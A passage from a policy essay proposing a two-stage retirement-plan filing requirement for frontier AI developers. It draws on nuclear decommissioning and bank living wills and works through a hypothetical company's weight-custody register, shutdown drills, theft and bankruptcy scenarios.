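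Britain's stricter rule will take even longer to judge, because no station built under the Energy Act 2008 has opened yet. If Sizewell C runs for its planned sixty years, nobody will know until almost the end of the century whether the programme the minister approved in 2025 was adequate.

Connecticut Yankee and Maine Yankee are a more useful comparison because they shut down within about a year of each other under the same federal rules. One cost twice its estimate, while the other stayed close to its estimate. The rules mattered less than the condition of the site and how the owners managed their contracts. Both owners signed fixed-price contracts for the whole job before anyone knew how much contamination there was, and EPRI blames these contracts for some of the disputes and delays. It recommends dividing the work into smaller projects and planning each one as new information comes in.

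The case for setting money aside is stronger, because a separate trust survives the owner's bankruptcy even if the original cost estimate was wrong.

### Living wills for banks

The owner of a closed reactor has years to correct a bad plan, if it can pay. A bank can run out of cash in two days, so its plan has to work at once. This makes it more important that staff have practised the steps, that someone has the authority to order them and that they can act quickly. Withdrawing an AI model in an emergency is closer to a bank failure in this respect.

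After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required the largest American banking groups to write plans for their own failure, usually called living wills. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 asks each group to explain how it could go through "rapid and orderly resolution", which means winding it down or restructuring it without a public rescue or a wider crisis. The plan must include:

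- how the group protects its insured bank from risks in its other businesses;
- who owns what within the group, with its assets, debts and contractual obligations;
- which parts of the group guarantee each other's debts, who its main trading partners are, and who holds its collateral.

The regulators' detailed rules also require a strategy for the failure itself, including how the group would keep its critical operations going. Each plan has a public part and a confidential part. The plan does not bind a bankruptcy court, much as the technical half of the Sizewell C programme does not bind its operator.

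The plans go to the Federal Reserve, which supervises banking groups, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The two agencies judge whether each plan is credible and would allow an orderly resolution under the ordinary bankruptcy code. If they jointly decide that a plan falls short, the group has to submit a better one. If it fails to fix the problems, they can impose stricter capital requirements or limit its growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business, with the bank staying open throughout.

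### The rejections of 2014 and 2016

In August 2014 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve criticised the plans of eleven large banking groups, some of them thousands of pages long. The FDIC formally found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not, so the penalties in the Act did not apply. Both agencies objected that the plans made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and foreign regulators would behave in a crisis, and that the banks had not made, or sometimes even identified, the changes that would make them easier to wind down.

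In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. By December all except Wells Fargo had fixed the deficiencies, so the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it submitted a better plan.

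The system was slow to become strict, partly because two agencies had to agree. The first plans arrived in 2012, and the first joint rejection came almost four years later. An AI regulator would probably also need several rounds to learn what a good retirement plan looks like, and developers might release and retire several generations of models in the meantime.

### Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic

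Silicon Valley Bank's parent company did not have to file a section 165(d) plan because its assets were below the main size threshold, which Congress had raised from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018. First Republic had no parent holding company, so the section didn't apply to it. But both banks filed a different kind of plan with the FDIC in December 2022, under a separate rule for large insured banks.

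The first of those plans was about three months old when Silicon Valley Bank failed. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published in April 2023, compares these withdrawals with those at Washington Mutual, where customers withdrew about $19 billion over sixteen days in 2008.

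The review also found that the bank had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility. It lacked the collateral and operational arrangements to borrow quickly. This is perhaps the clearest case in which a rehearsal would have helped more than a longer written plan, although a bank losing deposits that fast might have failed anyway.

The authorities changed course over the weekend. On Friday the FDIC moved only the insured deposits to a new bank, which left the great majority of deposits out of reach because they were above the insurance limit. On Sunday officials used an emergency exception to protect all depositors, and on Monday the FDIC opened a temporary "bridge" bank to keep the business running. First Citizens, another American bank, bought most of it two weeks later. The FDIC initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20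 billion.

First Republic took longer to fail. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it in March to restore confidence, but in late April it disclosed that customers had withdrawn more than $100 billion in the first quarter. The FDIC had weeks to look for a buyer and sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase on 1 May, at an estimated cost to the fund of $13 billion. In its review that September, the FDIC attributed the failure mainly to a loss of confidence after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, made worse by First Republic's reliance on uninsured deposits.

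The FDIC strengthened its planning rule in 2024. In 2025 it stopped requiring banks to describe a hypothetical failure, and asked instead for information that would help the FDIC run a failed bank briefly and sell it. This seems sensible, because a bank can't predict what will bring it down but can say which computer systems it needs, who its key staff are and how quickly a buyer could inspect its loans.

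### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had a much more developed plan. If the bank failed, the Swiss regulator would impose losses on the parent company's shareholders and convert the company's bonds into new shares, restoring its capital while its subsidiaries stayed open. By March 2023 the bank had about 73 billion Swiss francs of debt that the regulator could write off or convert.

The authorities prepared to carry out the plan and then chose not to. On 19 March they arranged for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Swiss law also had no permanent arrangement for the government to guarantee emergency loans to a failing bank, so ministers had to authorise such guarantees by emergency decree.

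The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, reviewed the case in October 2023 and concluded that the planning had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the sale. They may have got better terms from UBS as a result, though nobody can test that. Critics can fairly reply that a plan has little value if ministers are afraid to use it. Part of the problem was that no country had tried such a plan on a bank of that size, and a desk exercise could not have fully removed the doubt about whether it would work.

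This difficulty should be smaller for AI models. A developer can practise withdrawing a model by cutting off a small share of its users for an hour, whereas a bank can't rehearse a failure on its real customers without causing one.

### Whether the exercise changed the banks

Some of the best evidence for living wills comes from banks that never failed. In 2014, regulators told the largest banking groups to simplify their legal structures, ensure that shared services such as computing would continue in a failure, and change their financial contracts. Many of those contracts let a trading partner cancel a deal and seize collateral as soon as the bank's parent filed for bankruptcy, which had added to the chaos when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Later in 2014, eighteen large banks agreed to a standard clause that delays such cancellations. They could not have negotiated that change with thousands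 of trading partners over a weekend.

The banks also became somewhat simpler. Linda Goldberg and April Meehl found in *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (2020) that the largest American groups had reduced their number of legal entities, though they still operated in many kinds of business. Living wills were probably one reason, but new capital rules and lower profits also encouraged banks to close or sell units.

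Investors seem to have taken the plans seriously too. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), by Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina, used a weighted mix of similar firms to estimate what the affected banks would have paid for funding without the rule. They found that living wills raised the banks' annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about a tenth of their total funding cost. The effect was stronger for the banks that regulators had considered most important to the financial system. They argue that investors had become less confident of a government rescue and wanted to be paid for the extra risk. The banks faced several other new rules at about the same time, so the exact figure is uncertain.

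All these banks were already operating when they wrote their first plans, and much of the benefit came from revising the plans after criticism. Their experience supports requiring AI developers to update and rehearse a retirement plan while a model is in service, but it is weaker evidence for filing the plan before training, except where a change is hard to make later. One such change was the clause on cancelling contracts, which had to be in place before the crisis. Another is encrypting a model's weights before the first save.

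## What a two-stage filing requirement would contain

A developer would file an initial plan before training and could start the run straight away. It would need approval only for a final plan, before publishing the model's weights or deleting the last copy of them. The full scheme described here combines nuclear practice with recent AI proposals, in the form that critics would probably find hardest to dismiss. No government, company or campaign group is known to have proposed all of it.

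### The two stages

The scheme covers companies rather than particular models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends this for frontier AI rules in general. Developers have a reason to keep a model just below any compute threshold, and it is hard to define what counts as training compute. For example, if a run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier saved version, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. A company's total spending is easier to measure. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, uses both tests and covers developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model with 10²⁶ operations.

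Under this hypothetical scheme, a company that spends or is about to spend $100 million a year on training files one company-wide retirement plan, then adds a short annex before each large training run. The company is bound by its commitments about copies, encryption keys, drills and custody, but not by its forecasts, such as how long the model will stay in service. The regulator can comment on the annex but can't delay the run.

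A company that starts a run without filing needs to face a serious penalty. The FRONTIER Act, now in the House, would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency rules, according to Rep. Trahan's office. At that rate, a 90-day run without an annex could bring a fine of up to $90 million.

The developer updates the annex when something important happens:

| Event | Deadline | What the developer adds |
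|---|---|---|
| The model crosses a capability threshold in the company's safety framework | Four business days | Tighter access to the weights, and whether publication is still an option |
| Release | Before the release | Cloud partners, notice periods and dependent products |
| Security breach | Four business days | Which copies and keys the breach affects |
| Change of ownership | Before the new owner receives the keys | The new owner's acceptance of the plan, and its money for custody |

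The four-day deadline comes from ARI, which proposes it for important changes in how far a company has automated its own AI research. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would allow 15 days to report a serious incident such as the theft of weights. That seems long, because a thief with suitable hardware could use the model within hours.

The final plan is due when the developer wants to delete the last usable copy of a released model or publish its weights, since it can't undo either step. The developer doesn't need approval to store the weights, delete spare copies, or delete the hundreds of versions the software saves partway through training. The regulator has 60 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, a request to delete stays pending, because storage is cheap, while a request to publish counts as granted. The default for publishing favours developers, and a more cautious law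 would reverse it for models above a capability threshold.

Emergency withdrawal needs no prior approval, but the developer must report it within 72 hours. The developer may also immediately destroy the keys at a compromised site, provided one sealed copy survives elsewhere.

A developer that sells to the military might be unable to withdraw the military's copies without government approval, and its retirement plan should disclose this. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without federal knowledge and approval.

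### The four nuclear purposes applied to a model

An initial nuclear plan has to identify the options, show that decommissioning is feasible, ensure there will be enough money and estimate the waste.

The **options** in a nuclear decommissioning plan carry over well to an AI retirement plan. Instead of choosing between prompt and delayed dismantling, a developer would choose between deleting, storing and publishing the weights. It can't sensibly make that choice before training, but it can keep all three options open. For instance, encrypting every saved version keeps secure deletion possible, while promising early to publish would rule out deletion and storage.

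The **feasibility** requirement also applies to AI, and a developer can demonstrate it more directly than a nuclear operator can. An operator can't rehearse dismantling a reactor that still has to run for sixty years, but a developer can practise withdrawal on its previous model and test key destruction on a file of random numbers the same size as the weights.

**Funds** become nearly trivial, apart from a reserve to guard the weights if the company fails.

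**Quantities** change the most. The size of the weight file is easy to work out and matters little, but the number of copies is important and can change every day, a problem nuclear operators don't have with drums of waste. The plan therefore needs a register of copies that the developer keeps up to date, rather than a single estimate.

### A sample plan

Norfield is an invented company. It is about to train N4, a model with two trillion parameters, at sites in Ohio and Norway. Two cloud partners, A and B, will sell access to the model. Norfield will also use it in Pip, a companion app whose users talk to the same character every day.

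The training software will save a version every six hours for 90 days, or 360 in total, and keep the latest 20 at each site. Norfield files this register of where copies will be:

| Location | Planned contents | Key | When Norfield removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Latest 20 saved versions, later the copies that serve Pip | K1 | 30 days after withdrawal |
| Norway | The same 20 versions | K2 | 30 days after release |
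| Offline vault | One copy of the finished weights | K3 | Only under an approved final plan |
| Partner A | Copies that serve customers | K4 | 10 days after withdrawal |
| Partner B | Copies that serve customers | K5 | 10 days after withdrawal |

The rest of the annex is also short:

| Entry | What Norfield commits to |
|---|---|
| Key custody | Tamper-resistant devices hold K1, K2, K4 and K5, and two named officers can jointly order their destruction. Norfield splits K3 into three parts, for its head of security, its chief lawyer and an outside custodian. Any two parts restore the key |
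| Shutdown drill | Before release and every six months, Norfield cuts off 1 per cent of users at each partner for an hour, then all users in one test country. The target for a full withdrawal is four hours |
| User notice | 60 days for software developers and 180 days for Pip users. In an emergency there is no notice, but users get an explanation and a way to export their chats within 24 hours |
| Retention period | Ten years after withdrawal, or longer if a court needs the weights |
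| Successor custodian | A named university computing centre has signed an agreement to take the vault copy. A deposit of $1 million, outside Norfield's control, pays for the first year |

An examiner should notice that under K3, Norfield's two officers could delete the model without telling anyone. With this method of splitting a key, one part alone is useless, so destroying any two parts destroys the key. The examiner could ask Norfield to give one of the officers' parts to a second outsider.

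Norfield gives Pip users longer notice because losing a companion can be much harder than changing a supplier. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes research by Banks on the closure of Soulmate AI, another companion service. Some users saw the loss as a technical deletion, and others as the death of a person.

Filing would also leave a public record of notice periods. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source projects move from one model to another, left Google out of its main analysis of notice lengths because Google's page doesn't keep a record of when each exact shutdown date was announced.

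Norfield could prove that it still has the vault copy without showing it to anyone. *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a developer register a fingerprint of the weight file, a short number computed from it, and then regularly publish a mathematical proof that it still holds the matching file. An outside auditor has to check the original file, since a company could otherwise register and keep a file of zeros. The method proves that Norfield has at least one copy, but it can't prove that no others exist.

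### A theft and a bankruptcy

Nine months after release, an engineer at partner B copies N4's weights from the memory of a running machine, where they are unencrypted. Partner B notices two days later.

Norfield's logs show which machines were using K5, so investigators can start with one partner and a few dozen employees. Norfield cuts off partner B and destroys K5, which makes the encrypted files there unreadable. The thief's copy still works, and so will any system that someone builds with it, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

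Suppose Norfield now asks to delete N4 completely, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. The regulator should refuse. Now that the model has been stolen, investigators need the vault copy to find out what the thief can do with it, and deleting that copy would no longer keep the model away from anyone.

In a separate scenario, Norfield goes bankrupt fourteen months after release. Under its plan, the custodian can collect the vault copy, and the deposit pays guards for a year.

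Pip is harder to fund. If the app needs 500 processors at $3 an hour each, running it for the promised 180 days would cost about $6.5 million, which the deposit doesn't cover. Some subscribers would keep paying, but many would probably leave. Norfield should have filed a shorter notice period for insolvency, such as two weeks, and added the cost of about $500,000 to the deposit.

Then a buyer offers to take over N4. It accepts the plan, shows that it can pay for custody and receives the keys. The scheme doesn't stop a buyer that intends to run the model with weaker safeguards. Giving the regulator the power to refuse buyers would prevent this, but it would also let the regulator decide who may own a frontier model. The custody agreement also needs a law that makes it enforceable against creditors.

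### Boilerplate

A developer could file the same polished text for every model. Frimpong describes a related problem, "paper compliance", in which an organisation has the right documents but lacks the ability or authority to act on them.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found this weakness in the transparency rules OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under those rules, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact. The yearly audit would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Khan wants a fixed list of contents, a set schedule, a place to file, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a complete confidential version for the regulator.

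Those requirements would suit retirement plans, and most of Norfield's entries are already numbers or names that an examiner can check. The examiner can time a drill, or look for unregistered copies on machines chosen at random. Suppose a company has 5,000 storage servers and has forgotten copies on 50 of them. Checking 20 servers would give the examiner an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of those copies, and checking 300 would raise that to about 95 per cent.

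If the company has hidden a single copy, the same check of 300 servers would have only a 6 per cent chance of finding it. Audits of this kind are good at catching carelessness, but they often miss deliberate cheating, which whistleblowers are probably better able to expose.

### Delay and competition

Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that US limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. Industry critics objected to the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

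In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI accepts a compulsory government evaluation before the most capable models are released, but the evaluator could only recommend changes, not block a release. A developer could go ahead without penalty if the evaluation ran late. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would have developers attest before each major release that they had followed their own safety framework. Anthropic goes further and supports some way to block or deter unsafe deployments. All three companies tie their filings to release or to the calendar, so a filing before training would be a new requirement.

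The main reply is that the initial plan involves no waiting. Norfield can start training the same afternoon it files its annex. Approval comes later, when the model is normally out of service and a two-month delay does almost no harm. This reply fails for companies that publish their weights on release day, because they would need approval before launching.

The paperwork could still burden a new company. Khan compares the audit and evaluation rules in OpenAI's proposal to a tollbooth that a startup meets when it reaches the frontier. A company that spends $100 million on training can presumably afford a key-storage system and a few drills, but the law should keep the $100 million threshold from falling over time.

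### Scarce expertise

The obvious American regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts its budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. A House draft would provide that amount for 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about the government's lack of technical expertise. A weak agency can make a strict rule meaningless, and Khan argues that OpenAI's proposed evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases.

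Reviewing initial plans would take relatively little AI expertise, because checking key custody and server logs is ordinary security auditing. There wouldn't be many plans either, since Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each starts four large runs a year and updates every annex four times, the regulator would receive 100 documents a year. At a week each, two or three people could review them, though drills and inspections would need a larger team.

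Final plans are harder to review because the regulator needs scarce specialists to judge what people could do with a model before it decides whether the developer may publish it. Google suggests an industry-funded regulator, supervised by the government, that could pay market salaries. According to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. Higher salaries might solve the hiring problem, but Google's version would put industry representatives on the regulator's board. Sexton raises a related concern that private auditors could approve companies without real scrutiny if those companies pay them.

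### Political misuse

A regulator that can refuse a plan can use that power against a company it dislikes. Since the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, this has been the most serious objection to requiring approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and voiced suspicion that the administration wanted to hurt Anthropic. Just Security quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who saw a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

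Critics with different politics agree that the government already runs a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June about the executive order on testing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar case after the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary" framework in August and kept it secret.

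Several proposals try to limit such a power:

- Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It would have to go to court for a remedy.
- ARI would let an emergency order take effect immediately, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.
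- The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce justify an order at a hearing. It would also stop every other federal official from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the scheme outlined here, the regulator could not refuse an initial plan. It could refuse a final plan on three grounds: a court or investigator needs the weights, the plan doesn't cover every copy of them, or publishing them would spread a dangerous ability that no public model has. A hostile government would probably use the third ground, because it depends most on judgement. A developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court, which could ask how the regulator had treated similar models.

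Because the register lists every copy, it would also be very useful to a government that wanted to seize a model or to a hacker who broke into the regulator. The developer should therefore keep the detailed register on its own premises, show it to examiners there, and file only the totals and the fingerprint.

### Moving abroad and publishing the weights

A developer might threaten to move to a country without the rule. That threat is less believable if the rule requires a short filing rather than a licence to train, because moving thousands of processors and the people who run them costs far more than keeping a register. Like the EU's law, the rule can also cover any company that sells access to a model in the country, wherever the company trains it. It would not cover a company that uses its model only internally.

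Open-weight developers can't recall a model once they have published it. Their initial plan should therefore state that publication is the intended end state and describe what they will do before then, such as testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

Once weights are published, liability could partly replace recall. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make a developer strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the weights or their derivatives. Victims would not need to prove a defect. But the weights will last longer than five years, and a small developer could never pay for a catastrophe.

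Requiring approval of the final plan is hardest to defend for open-weight developers. Their final plan is due on release day, so approval would amount to a licence to publish, even though the scheme avoids requiring a licence to train. One compromise would require approval only if the model is more capable than every model already available for download. Otherwise the developer would only have to file the plan. The FRONTIER Act is milder than this compromise. Its text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. In that case, the developer would have to publish a report but wouldn't need permission to release the weights.

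### Three simpler rules

A legislature could get some of the same benefits with less machinery.

| Rule | Theft during training | Emergency | Bankruptcy | Final decision on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filing | Encryption and a register from the first save | Regular drills | Custodian and deposit | Regulator approves deletion or publication |
| Filing before deployment | No plan yet | Regular drills | Custodian and deposit | Could be the same |
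| Tested shutdown without a plan | Can stop the run but not the thief | Regular drills | No provision | No provision |
| Security for as long as the weights exist | Protection from the first save | No provision | The duty continues, perhaps without money | Developer may store the weights indefinitely |

Filing before deployment would fit most easily into current laws, which already require a report by the time of release. The developer would also know by then what its model can do. But if someone stole a saved version on the sixtieth day of training, there might be no register to consult, and the stolen version might not be encrypted.

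The cheapest option is to require a tested shutdown capability but no retirement plan. California's SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability. Drills would probably have helped in June, when Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. This requirement may be enough for a legislature worried mainly about emergencies.

Lasting security duties have the widest support. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all want developers to protect unpublished weights. The EU's voluntary code extends that duty to withdrawn models, which earn nothing and which the company may lose interest in guarding. A law requiring developers to encrypt weights from the first save and keep a register of copies would provide most of the protection that justifies filing before training. A legislature could then leave the rest of the plan until release, but an outsider would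 lose the chance to check the encryption before there was anything to steal.
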